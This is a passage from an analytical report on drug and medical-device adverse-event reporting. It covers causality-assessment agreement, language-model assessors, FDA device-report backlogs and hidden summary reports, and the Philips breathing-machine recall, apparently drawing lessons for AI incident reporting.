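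| Mouton and colleagues | Same | Liverpool tool | 0.27 |
| Varallo and colleagues | 4 assessors, 44 cases | WHO-UMC categories | 0.36 |
| Ha and colleagues | 3 assessors, 337 drug-event pairs | WHO-UMC categories | 0.76 |

Kappa for the WHO-UMC categories alone ranges from 0.36 to 0.76, so the people and the cases seem to affect agreement at least as much as the method does. Training may improve agreement. The three experts in Ha and colleagues missed their target kappa of 0.50 in a first pilot, discussed their differences, and reached 0.64 in a second. They had learned to read the criteria the same way, but their answers could still have been wrong.

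### Language models as assessors

In a 2025 test, GPT-3.5 correctly followed WHO's algorithm for vaccine reactions in only 34% of 150 reports on COVID-19 vaccines. Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment*, got better results from small models trained on medical text. The best one matched two experts' Naranjo category in 63.3% of 150 reports, but their exact score in only 36. The models also tended to answer confidently where the experts had written "unknown". The two experts agreed on every question in every report, which is so unlike other studies that it raises doubts about how independently they worked.

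GPT-5.2 made a similar mistake on the 723 FDA cases. It often inferred that the timing fit when the dates were missing and the experts had given no points. At first it matched the experts' category 45% of the time. Heckmann and colleagues raised this to 72% on a sample of 100 cases by adjusting, for each case, the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. They compared the output with the experts' answers to guide the adjustments, so the 72% doesn't measure how well the model would do on a report no expert had seen.

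Ha and colleagues tested four models from OpenAI and Google with the WHO-UMC categories. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.64 against the experts' majority view. It correctly identified about 90% of the "unlikely" cases but only 28% of the "possible" ones. The researchers selected cases with complete treatment dates, so ordinary reports would probably be harder to classify.

Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026), in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, divided the work among four AI agents, including one that searched the medical literature and one that checked drug labels. A junior assessor turned the agents' output into Naranjo scores. The resulting categories matched the experts' for 79.4% of 1,562 drug-event pairs, with a kappa of 0.59, but kappa was only 0.27 on the Naranjo question about other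 causes. The overall agreement probably overstates what the agents can do, because the junior assessor also seems to have drafted the experts' reference answers, and a single report supplied nearly a quarter of the pairs.

Newer models may reason better, but they can't recover a hepatitis test that the reporter left out.

### Whether the scores help

Defenders of scored questionnaires argue that the structure makes an assessor's reasoning explicit. If two assessors score the man on drug X at 6 and 4, they can compare their answers and find that they disagree about question 5. Experts who only write "probable" or "possible" leave no such answers to compare. Mouton and colleagues quote a critic who called expert judgment "neither reproducible, valid, nor accountable".

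Opponents of the scores reply that the numbers look more precise than they are. On the Naranjo scale, liver failure gets the same two points for timing whether it begins 24 days or two years after the first dose. Partly for this reason, LiverTox describes the scale as of limited use for liver injury. It cites a Spanish study in which two reviewers assessed 225 suspected liver injuries. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.17 with the Naranjo scale and 0.71 with RUCAM, a system that takes the details of liver injury into account.

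A fixed structure can also discard evidence. Mouton and colleagues found that in about half of the assessments with the Liverpool tool, the raters never reached the question about rechallenge. In three cases, including bleeding in a patient on warfarin and low blood sugar in a patient on insulin, both raters using the WHO-UMC categories rated the drug a "certain" cause, while both raters using the Liverpool flowchart rated it "probable".

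Answering the questions also still requires judgment. Naranjo's assessors disagreed most about other possible causes of the event, with pharmacists answering differently from physicians, and the South African raters were divided in the same way. Some researchers object to making agreement the goal, because disagreement between experts helps show how uncertain a case is.

The ten answers are valuable, as the defenders say, but the critics are right to distrust the total. A score of 4 could come from a report missing a man's hepatitis tests or from one missing the date he started the drug. An agency that stores only the total can't tell which to request.

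### When one case is close to decisive

The FDA accepts that even a single report can be persuasive if it includes a positive rechallenge, in which the patient falls sick on the drug, recovers off it and falls sick again after restarting it. This is strong evidence because it compares the same person, with the same existing illness, on and off the drug. If a second liver failure is 50 times as likely when drug X is to blame, the odds in the Bayesian example rise from 20:1 to 1,000:1. The evidence is weaker for conditions that come and go, such as migraine, because another attack might have happened anyway.

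A case can also be convincing without rechallenge if the event follows directly from what the drug does, as low blood sugar does from insulin. A toxic level of the drug in the blood makes the case even stronger. But doctors already know about most of these effects, so regulators seldom learn anything new from such cases.

### From single cases to a series

Regulators therefore use most single-case judgments as a step toward assessing a group of reports, such as the FDA's case series. In Europe, according to Cutroneo and colleagues, reviewers must clinically review the reports behind a statistical finding. They check that the reports contain enough information, describe a similar illness and suggest that the drug was the cause. There is no standard method for this review.

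A series of cases can be more convincing than any one of them. The man on drug X might have had an infection that his tests missed. But if all eight patients fell ill in their fourth week and recovered after stopping the drug, missed infections would be a poor explanation for the whole series. More reports don't help, though, if they all lack the same fact. If none of the eight reports includes a hepatitis test, hepatitis could still explain every case.

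Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment* explains that a signal typically requires more than one report. The centre's assessors judge each report individually, then apply the Bradford Hill criteria to the series as a whole. These criteria are a 1965 list of considerations for inferring cause, such as whether the finding is consistent and whether a higher dose has a greater effect.

Full causality assessment takes so much time that UMC reserves it for a few candidates. *Paediatric safety signals identified in VigiBase* (Star, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) describes a search for unknown side effects in children. A statistical screen produced 55,108 combinations of drug, event and age group, and staff spent a week reviewing 472 of them. They set aside 291 as already known and 152 because the reports pointed to another cause or contained too little information. Two more had to wait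 for better reports. Experts then examined the individual cases behind the remaining 27 and found eight signals, three of which later led to additions to a drug's label.

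## FDA device reports that were received but not read

The eight reports on drug X could become a case series only because somebody read them. But for decades the FDA received more reports on medical devices, which range from thermometers to implanted heart valves, than its analysts could read. For almost twenty years, it also kept millions of these reports out of its public database, MAUDE.

### Who has to report

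Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to. They must also report any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, so most malfunction reports describe near misses. Suppose a ventilator shuts down and a nurse standing beside it keeps the patient breathing with a hand pump. The patient is unharmed, but the manufacturer still has to report the failure because the nurse might be in another room next time.

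Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) sets out the deadlines:

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Events that call for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public | FDA | 5 working days |
| Hospital or nursing home | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
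| Hospital or nursing home | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

Hospitals don't have to report malfunctions, and doctors who use devices in their own offices don't have to report anything. Congress gave hospitals their reporting duties in 1990 because their staff see both the patient and the device. But from 1992 to 1995, hospitals and nursing homes reported only 978 deaths to the FDA, while manufacturers reported 5,976. Part of the gap arose because manufacturers then had to pass on every report from a health professional, even if they believed their device was not to blame.

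More than 95% of device reports now come from manufacturers, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. An AI regulator will depend on developers to learn about most problems, as the FDA depends on device manufacturers.

### The backlog of the 1990s

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a constant backlog as early as 1989. The backlog described in its report that year, *Medical Devices*, included more than 10,000 malfunction reports that the FDA had not finished analyzing.

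Manufacturers filed about 19,000 reports a year from 1987 to 1990 and more than 70,000 a year over the next four years. Problems with silicone breast implants accounted for nearly a third of their reports from 1992 to 1994. According to GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997), the FDA had no money for its contractor to hire more people to enter the reports into the database, so it told the contractor to enter deaths and serious injuries first. Between March 1994 and April 1995, about 48,900 malfunction reports piled up, and many were not entered until 1996.

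The FDA replied that it had screened these reports for hazards that needed immediate attention, and that the delay had not put the public at risk. But a quick screening can only catch reports that are alarming on their own. GAO pointed out that reports needing no immediate action can still lead to a fix when grouped with others. An analyst searching the database could not find such a group while the reports in it were missing.

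The reporting program cost about $8 million in 1996 and used the equivalent of about 80 full-time staff, including computer support and field inspectors. Only 15 people, 14 of them nurses, evaluated the reports. To read all of the roughly 100,000 reports received in 1995, each evaluator would have had to read about 6,700 a year, or 27 every working day. To reduce the load, a computer screened reports of known complications and passed a sample to the analysts.

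GAO also tried to find out what happened after somebody read a report. It chose 30 that manufacturers had filed after hearing from hospitals, and 29 contained neither a final finding on the cause nor any corrective action. The FDA had once recorded a conclusion for every case but gave this up as too much work. It could link 1,099 of its 4,365 recalls from 1985 to 1995, or 25%, to event reports, but it didn't track how long it took to act on a report.

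Two of GAO's examples suggest how much the FDA's response time varied. In February 1985, a child plugged the leads of a baby's breathing monitor into a power cord and electrocuted the baby. The FDA issued a safety alert in June, and all 31 manufacturers it contacted either changed their leads or explained why their device was safe. The FDA took much longer to issue an alert about hospital beds. Between January 1990 and June 1995, it received 102 reports of patients trapped in side rails and other parts of beds, and 68 of the patients died, but it didn't issue an alert until August 1995. The danger of the monitor leads was obvious from one death, but somebody had to compare the bed reports to see that they described the same hazard.

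### The inspector general's findings

In 2009, the inspector general of the US health department examined how the FDA had handled device reports from 2003 to 2007. The number of reports per year rose from 72,866 to 150,210 over that period. The FDA assigned only 10% of malfunction reports to an analyst, and the analysts read fewer than a third of those within 30 days and fewer than half within 60 (described in Shapiro (2010), *The MDR Reporting System Badly Needs Reform*).

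At that pace, an analyst had read at most about 3% of all malfunction reports within a month. The Institute of Medicine applies the same reading times to device reports in general, which would be more worrying because some of those describe deaths.

Reading a tenth of the reports might be enough to catch common faults. If the FDA had picked its 10% at random, analysts would have had a 90% chance of seeing at least one report of a hazard with 22 reports, a 52% chance for a hazard with seven, and a 10% chance for a hazard with one. Random sampling is therefore most likely to miss a problem when it is new and has few reports, which is also when an early warning would be most useful.

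The FDA was also slow to read the most urgent reports. From 2003 to 2006, analysts read fewer than 1% of the five-day reports within five days of receiving them. The figure rose to 6% in 2007, or about three of the 54 five-day reports that manufacturers filed that year. Since 54 reports a year is only about one a week, the FDA could have read them on time if it had been able to find them. They most likely waited in the same queue as the other reports.

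The inspector general concluded that the FDA did not use the reports systematically to detect and address safety problems. This conclusion rests partly on missing records, so the agency may have done more than it could prove. The analysts wrote down little about their reviews, and the FDA had no system for recording which reports had led to an inspection, according to HealthLeaders Media's *FDA Review of Adverse Events Caused By Medical Devices Is Inadequate* (2009). Half of the reports that manufacturers filed in 2007 lacked details such as the model number, and 11% didn't describe what had happened.

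One FDA project did improve the quality of reports. In the 1990s, ECRI, a nonprofit that studies device safety, had suggested to GAO that only a sample of hospitals should have to report, so that the FDA could train them properly and spend more time on analysis. In 2002, the FDA started MedSun, a network that grew to 350 hospitals and other facilities, and trained their risk managers. Facilities outside the network still had to report. In 2007, 252 of the facilities in MedSun reported an adverse event, compared with 267 of the thousands outside it. Facilities that joined were probably keener to begin with, but that can hardly explain such a large difference.

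### The surgical staplers

The FDA also tried to reduce the number of reports its analysts had to read one by one. The 1996 regulation allowed it to exempt companies from the normal reporting rules, partly to avoid further backlogs. Larry Kessler, then an FDA official, proposed a way to use this power when about 15 reviewers were facing thousands of reports a month, many so similar that reading them was "mind-numbing", according to KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*. Alternative summary reporting, which began in 2000, let companies send a spreadsheet of known problems every three, six or twelve months instead of individual reports. Reviewers would scan it for new problems and sudden increases.

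This was a sensible way to handle repetitive reports, but the spreadsheets did not go into MAUDE. The program was small at first, and the FDA published the list of exempt devices. It later stopped publishing the list, and the program grew to about 100 devices. The FDA warned on its website that MAUDE might omit reports made under exemptions, but readers couldn't tell which devices this affected. Even Robert Califf, who led the FDA until 2017, said he had never heard of the program.

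Surgical staplers were among the first devices to get an exemption, because they malfunctioned often. A stapler cuts tissue and seals it in one step, and if it fails on a large blood vessel, the patient can bleed to death. After a stapler locked up during an appendix operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched MAUDE and found nothing about the problem. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

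In 2016, the public database, MAUDE, received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, less than 1% of the total, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went to the hidden database. Manufacturers still had to report deaths to MAUDE, and Medtronic, the market leader, reported more than 250 deaths related to staplers or staples after 2001. A surgeon could therefore learn that patients had died but would have thought the device seldom failed.

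The exemptions also made it impossible to compare companies fairly. Medtronic used them for stapler reports until July 2017, while Ethicon, the other major maker, said it never had. All else being equal, Ethicon's staplers would have looked more dangerous in MAUDE because Ethicon reported in the normal way. Medtronic's reports about staples, which MAUDE lists separately from staplers, rose from 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018, after the exemption ended. A change in reporting probably explains much of the rise, as it did with the air traffic controllers' reports to NASA.

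In June 2019, the FDA ended the program and published the hidden reports of 5.7 million incidents. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* counted more than 66,000 stapler incidents since 2001. Most often, the stapler didn't fire or fired malformed staples. Surgeons could now see how often staplers failed and how. The data left out what happened to the patients, so nobody could use it to count injuries.

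The FDA already had the stapler reports when KFF Health News revealed the program, and it began a safety review soon afterward. By October 2021 it had issued new guidance and moved staplers into a category with stricter oversight. The timing suggests that outside attention prompted the review, although the FDA maintained that the summaries had helped it act on problems.

The agency's defense of the program is stronger for other devices. Blood glucose meters accounted for 2.4 million of the hidden incidents and dental implants for 2.1 million, together almost four-fifths of the total. Reading these one at a time would have been a poor use of 15 people's time. But the summaries also included 59 deaths that companies should have reported individually, and KFF Health News found later corrections for only eight of them.

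### Summaries that are still allowed

Since 2018, the FDA has allowed manufacturers to report malfunctions in summary form for more than 5,600 types of device, 87% of all types. These summaries appear in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports, but one entry can represent 156 events, so counting entries understates the number of malfunctions. Under other exemptions, a company could file a single public injury report about pelvic mesh, an implant that supports the pelvic organs, and send the FDA a spreadsheet of 1,175 injuries alleged in lawsuits.

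A study in The BMJ found that the FDA also continued to grant exemptions for summary reporting after 2019 and never made them public. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, writes that in 57% of the resulting reports, the company had chosen a code meaning that it had identified no problem with the device or its use. Another 11% wrongly stated that they covered a single event, so anyone counting events would miss nearly 12,000 of them.

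### The dispute over malfunction reports

Shapiro concludes from the inspector general's findings that the FDA should stop requiring malfunction reports altogether. He argues that analysts read too few of them for anyone to call them essential. They make up the largest share of the reports, and in his view they would hide more than they revealed even if the FDA did analyze them. They also burden companies and the FDA. A company has to guess whether a malfunction would be "likely" to hurt someone if it recurred, and FDA inspectors spend time looking for missing reports that the agency will not read. Without malfunction reports, he expects the FDA would have a better chance of reading the rest on time.

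Device manufacturers had made a similar proposal in the 1990s, adding that inspectors could see malfunction records at their factories. GAO disagreed and called malfunction reports essential for finding dangerous faults before anyone dies. An FDA official told GAO that without them the agency would learn of a danger only after it had killed or seriously injured someone. Relying on factory visits also had a weakness, because GAO had found that the FDA missed legally required two-year inspections of many makers of riskier devices.

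The record gives only limited support to Shapiro. The FDA clearly learned little from reports it didn't read, but that doesn't show what it would have found in them. He is right about the volume. Malfunctions made up about a third of manufacturers' reports in the early 1990s and, according to BMJ Group figures, 65% (2.87 million of 4.43 million) from September 2019 to December 2022. But reports of deaths and injuries in that later period still averaged about 470,000 a year, nearly five times the total number of reports the FDA received in 1995, so dropping malfunctions would not have reduced the workload to a level the agency had ever managed. The FDA also read the five-day reports late even when there were only 54 of them.

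The evidence for GAO's position is also thin. Its examples of successful action were the breathing monitor, the hospital beds and a dialysis pump that leaked aluminum, and in all three the FDA acted after people had died. The stapler deaths were public before most of the malfunction reports came in. MAUDE reports are the most common starting point for the FDA's device safety warnings, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events Were Submitted Past Regulatory*, and GAO linked a quarter of recalls to event reports. Neither finding separates malfunction reports from reports of injuries and deaths.

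Malfunction reports seem worth keeping, mainly because the data on staplers were so misleading without them. But the FDA doesn't need a separate report for every glucose meter with a dead battery. Kessler's original plan, with a public list of exempt devices and a correct event count in each summary, would have saved most of the labor and given analysts time to read the first reports of an unfamiliar failure.

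### Searching health records for device problems

The FDA has also tried to depend less on reports. Its Sentinel system lets it search health records and insurance claims for harm from drugs, and in 2012 Congress told the agency to set up the same kind of active surveillance for devices.

Progress has been slow. GAO's *Medical Devices* (2024) found that the FDA planned to start with two products by December 2024: duodenoscopes, which are flexible tubes for viewing the small intestine, and surgical robots for removing gallbladders. The FDA wanted data on at least 10 million patients. By April 2024, its partners had approached 14 potential data suppliers and signed up one. The system needed about $8 million a year, but the FDA had set aside $5 million.

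The main technical obstacle is that health records and insurance claims seldom identify the device. Manufacturers must print a unique code on most devices, but the FDA can't make hospitals copy it into the patient's record. Researchers who tested the approach sometimes couldn't find enough patients with a given device to continue. These limits influenced the choice of the first two products. The FDA already knew that duodenoscopes could cause infections, and it picked the robots because their use was more likely to show up in the records. Neither product is a hard test of whether the system can find an unsuspected danger.

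### What AEMS changes

The FDA expects its new combined database, AEMS, to save about $120 million over five years, almost two-thirds of what the old databases would have cost to operate. *A Medical Device Manufacturer's First Introduction to the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring* (Boldrick and Fitzgerald, 2026) explains that AEMS is the drug database, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), under a new name. The FDA promised much the same move in 2009, when it told the inspector general that its device center would adopt FAERS by the end of 2010, according to FDAnews' *CDRH Working on MDR Protocol in Response to OIG Evaluation*.

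It is unclear whether device reports have moved to AEMS yet. The FDA set a deadline of the end of May 2026, and Chen (2026) wrote on June 4, in *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)*, that AEMS had replaced MAUDE. But *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (The Capitol Forum, 2026), published on July 15, still used MAUDE and described it as updated monthly. MAUDE therefore appears to have stayed in operation after the deadline, even if AEMS also held device reports by then.

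The move from MAUDE to AEMS should make device reports much easier for people outside the FDA to use. A MAUDE search covers only the last ten years and returns at most 500 records. According to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), AEMS should go back to 1986 and draw charts automatically. But the reporting duties stay the same, so a summary that omits the nature of the fault will be just as uninformative in AEMS.

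It is less clear that the FDA will analyze more reports. The agency promises "enhanced analytics", but the AI tools it has described remove personal details and digitize reports, which speeds up publication. Its launch announcement set no deadline for reading a report and mentioned no additional analysts. In *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems* (Al-Faruque, 2026), Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, faults the agency for designing the old systems to collect data rather than act on it. He expects the agency to use AI for an initial search for signals, because people alone could never get through so much material. He also worries that outsiders will draw wrong conclusions from reports that no expert has checked.

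Manufacturers filed about 1.3 million device reports a year between 2019 and 2022. If each analyst read 27 reports per working day, as in the 1990s, the FDA would need about 200 analysts to read them all.

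## Philips breathing machines: warnings that came late or never

Even with 200 analysts, the FDA could have read only the reports that manufacturers sent it. Philips Respironics, a US subsidiary of the Dutch company Royal Philips, withheld thousands of complaints about its breathing machines, some for about ten years. The machines included ventilators and CPAP machines, which blow air through a mask to keep a sleeper's airway open. From 2008, Philips put polyester-based polyurethane foam in them to make them quieter. In heat and humidity, this foam can crumble and give off chemicals, and the machine may then blow the particles and chemicals toward the patient's lungs.

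### Eleven years from complaint to recall

ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette reconstructed much of the history from company and government records and more than 200 interviews. Details of the tests come from an inspection report (FDA, 2021) and a letter to the company (FDA, 2022).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2010 | Philips finds "foam particles" in a machine that a customer returned, and doesn't tell the FDA |
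| End of 2014 | Philips has more than 500 complaints |
| November 2015 | Another Philips company is replacing ventilator parts in Japan because of crumbling foam |
| 2016 | Tests for Philips find that the foam resists heat and humidity badly and that another type does far better |
| April 2018 | Philips opens a preliminary inquiry into complaints about ventilators in Australia |
| June 2019 | Philips opens a formal investigation |
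| December 2020 | A company assessment finds that the degraded foam poses a "significant biological risk" |
| April 2021 | Philips tells the FDA and its investors about the problem |
| June 14, 2021 | Philips announces the recall |

Philips told the FDA's inspectors that it had attributed the Japanese repairs to cultural differences in how people respond to complaints. The inspectors found no sign that anyone had checked this. They also listed at least 14 tests, assessments and other warnings between April 2016 and January 2021 that had not led to an adequate or timely risk analysis. These were the inspectors' observations, not a final ruling by the agency.

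Philips says it received few complaints about the foam before the recall, evaluated them case by case, and understood their potential significance only in early 2021. Black dust in one machine could come from a dirty bedroom, so case-by-case evaluation may explain the delay in the first few years, but it is a poor explanation for the years after 2016, when the company had test results showing how the foam broke down.

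### What Philips held and what the FDA held

The two news organizations counted more than 3,700 complaints that Philips withheld from the FDA over 11 years. At least ten reported a patient's death, with little information about the cause. Philips says it originally decided that it didn't have to report these complaints, and that it handed them over after the recall "out of an abundance of caution". The FDA told the reporters that Philips should have submitted many complaints it had withheld.

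The FDA had much less information. According to FDA's *Problems Reported with Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines* (2024), Philips sent it 30 reports between 2011 and April 2021 that the company linked to foam breakdown. Eight came from the United States, and none mentioned an injury or death.

The reporters found that the FDA also had hundreds of reports describing contamination. One mentioned a "black powder substance" inside a ventilator. The agency told ProPublica that such debris could have come from outside the machine. It said staff read all complaints, but did not say when they had read these. Many earlier device reports had gone unread, and the reporters found no evidence that the agency acted on any of the reports about foam or contamination.

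The FDA had reason to take them seriously, because in 2014 it had co-hosted a meeting on ventilator safety that covered the danger of material inside the machines getting into patients' airways.

### What thirty reports could have shown

The database received thirty of these reports in ten years, or about three a year among hundreds of thousands. A statistical screen might still have picked them out, depending on how coders had filed them. Suppose a database holds 5 million reports, 10,000 of them about Philips breathing machines, and coders have filed 300 reports under "foam breakdown", including these 30. The expected number for Philips is 10,000 × 300 ÷ 5,000,000, or 0.6. The actual number, 30, is 50 times as high and would stand out on any of the usual measures.

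Now suppose the coders file the same 30 reports under "contamination", a broader term with 50,000 reports. The expected number for Philips is 100. If Philips otherwise has its normal share, the 30 extra reports bring its total to about 130. The ratio is 1.3, well below the usual threshold of 2, so the signal disappears.

A keyword search of the narratives avoids this problem. Searching reports on breathing machines for "foam" would have found most of the relevant ones but missed those that mentioned only black powder. More search terms would have found these too, but also many irrelevant reports. During the 2021 inspection, the FDA searched Philips's own complaint files for eight terms, including "foam", "black" and "airway", and found more than 222,000 complaints. According to the Disability Visibility Project's *Update on Philips CPAP, BiPAP and Ventilator Recall* (2022), Philips had confirmed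 1,254 complaints of foam breakdown in an April 2021 analysis, about one for every 177 the FDA's search found.

Royal Philips's chief executive objected that the FDA had greatly overcounted the relevant complaints, according to Medtech Insight's *‘A Very Broad Search’* (2021). The objection is fair, because a search for "airway" could match almost any complaint about a machine that holds airways open, but searching for "foam" alone would have been a reasonable first step.

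Someone would then have had to read the 30 reports together, which would have taken little more than a day at the pace of the FDA's analysts in the 1990s. An analyst who knew how the machines worked would have seen that the foam sat next to the air supply, and could have asked Philips how many similar complaints it had. An honest answer at the end of 2014 would have been more than 500.

This combination of a simple search and an expert reader looks the most promising, although it is easy to choose the right search term in hindsight. The FDA would also have needed a reason to spend a day on reports in which nobody was hurt, since triage by severity would have ranked them near the bottom. Philips wrote in its own hazard evaluations that patients might not recognize the harm or connect it to the machine, especially if it was a genetic mutation that caused illness years later. An agency that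 waits for injury reports will probably act too late on a hazard like this.

### The surge after the recall

After Philips announced the problem, foam reports to the FDA rose from about three a year to as many as 16,000 a month. The table uses the FDA's counts, and the monthly averages are approximate.

| Period | Reports received | Average per month | Reports of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 – April 2022 | More than 21,000 | 1,600 | 130 |
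| May – July 2022 | More than 48,000 | 16,000 | 57 |
| August – October 2022 | More than 21,000 | 7,000 | 106 |
| November – December 2022 | More than 8,000 | 4,000 | 81 |
| January – March 2023 | More than 6,000 | 2,000 | 44 |
| April – June 2023 | More than 4,000 | 1,300 | 32 |
| July – September 2023 | More than 7,000 | 2,300 | 111 |

Reports totaled more than 116,000, including 561 of deaths. The foam can't have become thousands of times more dangerous in the month Philips disclosed the problem. Philips (2023) attributes the increase to its own announcements, and publicity also increases reports about drugs. Tens of thousands of people joined lawsuits against the company, which may have prompted some reports. The 3,700 old complaints that Philips handed over make up only about 3% of the total.

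Some of the new complaints probably concerned machines whose foam was intact. Philips examined more than 60,800 returned devices, and Fierce Biotech's *Philips attributes foam breakdowns in recalled CPAP ventilators to ozone-based cleaners* reports that 422 of them had a formal complaint of foam breakdown. Only 18 of those showed visible damage. But visual inspection may have missed some damage, since the company's experts had concluded in 2021 that nobody could tell by looking how far the foam had broken down.

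The 561 death reports don't show how many people the machines killed. Many users were already ill, and some would have died during those two and a half years whatever machine they used. If a million people used the machines and 1% of them died each year from any cause, there would be 25,000 deaths over the period. All 561 reported deaths could be among these, but the machines could also have caused many deaths that nobody reported. Death reports also did not rise and fall with the total number of reports. The three months with the most reports had about half as many death reports as the last three months in the table.

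### What later testing found

Philips hired five independent laboratories to test its machines after the recall. In 2023 it concluded that its sleep machines were not expected to cause "appreciable harm". The FDA had found an earlier summary of the tests unpersuasive, partly because Philips had left unfavorable results out of its risk assessment. In October 2023, the agency asked for more testing. Philips (2026) says this testing is now complete and confirms the earlier findings, but that tests on the ventilators continue.

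Three experts reviewed four of the company's 2021 tests for the news organizations and disagreed with Philips. The foam had repeatedly tested positive for genotoxicity, the ability to cause mutations in cells, which can lead to cancer. Philips acknowledges these results but says an outside assessment found harm unlikely.

Studies of patients are more reassuring about cancer. Research in France and Canada found no higher risk among users of Philips machines, although the Canadian researchers didn't know how regularly patients had used them, and the French researchers said they needed more time and a larger sample. There is much less research on other illnesses. *There Was Something in the Air*, a 2025 case report, describes a single positive dechallenge, in which a patient's lung disease cleared up after they stopped using a recalled machine. The evidence so far doesn't show that the machines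 caused cancer, but it is too limited to rule out lung disease or harm that takes decades to appear.

### How updated dates hid late reports

To check whether a manufacturer met the 30-day deadline, an analyst needs the date the manufacturer learned of the event. The FDA told companies to update this date when they filed a follow-up report, and the public database showed only the latest one.

Suppose a company receives a complaint in March 2015, reports it in July 2021, and sends a follow-up in September 2021 after examining the machine. If it enters September 2021 as the date it became aware of the problem, the public can no longer see that it had known for six years.

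The reporters found this by getting the original reports from a private company that stores FDA data and comparing them with the public versions. They reviewed more than 100,000 reports filed since 2013 by two dozen large manufacturers, and the dates had changed on one in five. Olympus changed dates more than 2,000 times in reports on its duodenoscope, which had spread infections between patients.

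Philips and Olympus said they had followed the FDA's instructions, and the FDA confirmed that it tells companies to replace the dates. The agency keeps the earlier versions but did not explain the policy. An AI incident database could avoid the problem by preserving the date on which a developer first learned of an incident and recording the date of any new information in a separate field.

### Late reports from other manufacturers

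Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, measured how common late reporting is. They took 4,432,548 manufacturer reports that the FDA received from September 2019 to December 2022 and compared the date the company said it had learned of the event with the date the report arrived. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the results:

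| Time from company's notice to FDA's receipt | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days or less (on time) | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because dates were missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The press release's figure of more than 1.2 million late reports includes reports without usable dates, some of which may have been on time. Among reports with usable dates, 16% were late, and two-thirds of the late ones arrived after more than six months. The late reports included 1,004 deaths. Companies were late more often with high-risk devices (22.4%) than with low-risk ones (6.9%). The real figures could be worse, because the researchers had to rely on dates that manufacturers supplied.

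Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8% of the late reports. Becton Dickinson, Medtronic and Abbott were among the companies with the most, according to *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025), published by AHCJ, an association of health journalists. Everhart told AHCJ that a large proportion of late reports tend to arrive in a single month. This suggests to him that companies may have been holding back the information, though not necessarily in bad faith. Becton Dickinson said its reports came from a review of 2 million old service records after an inspection, not from customer complaints it had been late to report.

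An analyst who sorts late reports by arrival date could mistake an old problem for a sudden outbreak, so the analyst also needs the date of each event. But the concentration makes enforcement easier, because the FDA could deal with more than half of the late reports by pressing three companies.

### Enforcement and staff

The FDA can seek fines, injunctions and criminal charges against companies that report late, but seldom does. It sent device makers 27 warning letters in 2022, compared with 217 in 2012. Inspections began to fall in 2018, before the pandemic made factory visits difficult. The agency cited Philips in 2011 for withholding reports about scanners and defibrillators, yet as of 2023 the company had never faced criminal penalties for such delays. Olympus pleaded guilty in 2018 to holding back reports and agreed to pay tens of millions of dollars. Four years later, the FDA warned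 it again about late reports.

After the recall, the FDA was firmer with Philips. In March 2022, it ordered the company to notify patients properly, and in May it proposed to order repairs, replacements or refunds, a power it had not used in ten years. In April 2024, a court approved a settlement that stopped Philips from selling new breathing machines in the United States until it met certain conditions. Independent experts must also inspect how the company handles complaints and reports to the FDA.

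GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) covers 3,934 recalls from the 2020 to 2024 fiscal years. Manufacturers identified the problem in 96% of them and the FDA in 4%. The agency requested one of these recalls, and it has not ordered a device recall since 1992. Manufacturers usually hear about a fault first, so the FDA's small share doesn't show that reports to the agency are useless. In 2022, for example, FDA staff noticed reports of a breathing tube that could block a patient's airway. They wrote to health care providers, and the manufacturer issued a safety notice two days later. In another case, an inspector found that a company had not reported burns from its warming blankets, which the FDA could not have discovered by reading the reports it received.

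The FDA told GAO that it receives and reviews 2 to 4 million adverse event reports a year. It also said that it often lacks the staff to monitor recalls, so it concentrates on the most dangerous ones and on their early stages. The agency missed its three-month target for closing recalls in 74% of the recalls it closed, compared with 51% for recalls from 2005 to 2009.

In February 2025, the government laid off about 180 people from the FDA's device center, though it later reinstated some. Everhart expected the cuts to fall mainly on the staff who monitor devices already on the market, because fees from manufacturers help pay for reviewers of new ones. A federal hiring freeze also stopped the FDA from filling three recall positions it had started hiring for, and its contract for a fourth recall worker was canceled. GAO recommended that the health department work out how many recall staff the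 FDA needs, and the department agreed. The FDA had finished a workforce plan that ran to 2027, but its officials told GAO in early 2025 that they already considered it obsolete.

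## Text mining and language models for reading report narratives

A computer can search all 1.3 million device reports that manufacturers file in a year, but someone has to choose the search terms. In the Philips case, a search for "foam" would have missed the reports of black powder. Coded fields are similarly limited to the problems that the form's designers expected. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a list of AI techniques written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most incidents would now fall under "other" on that list.

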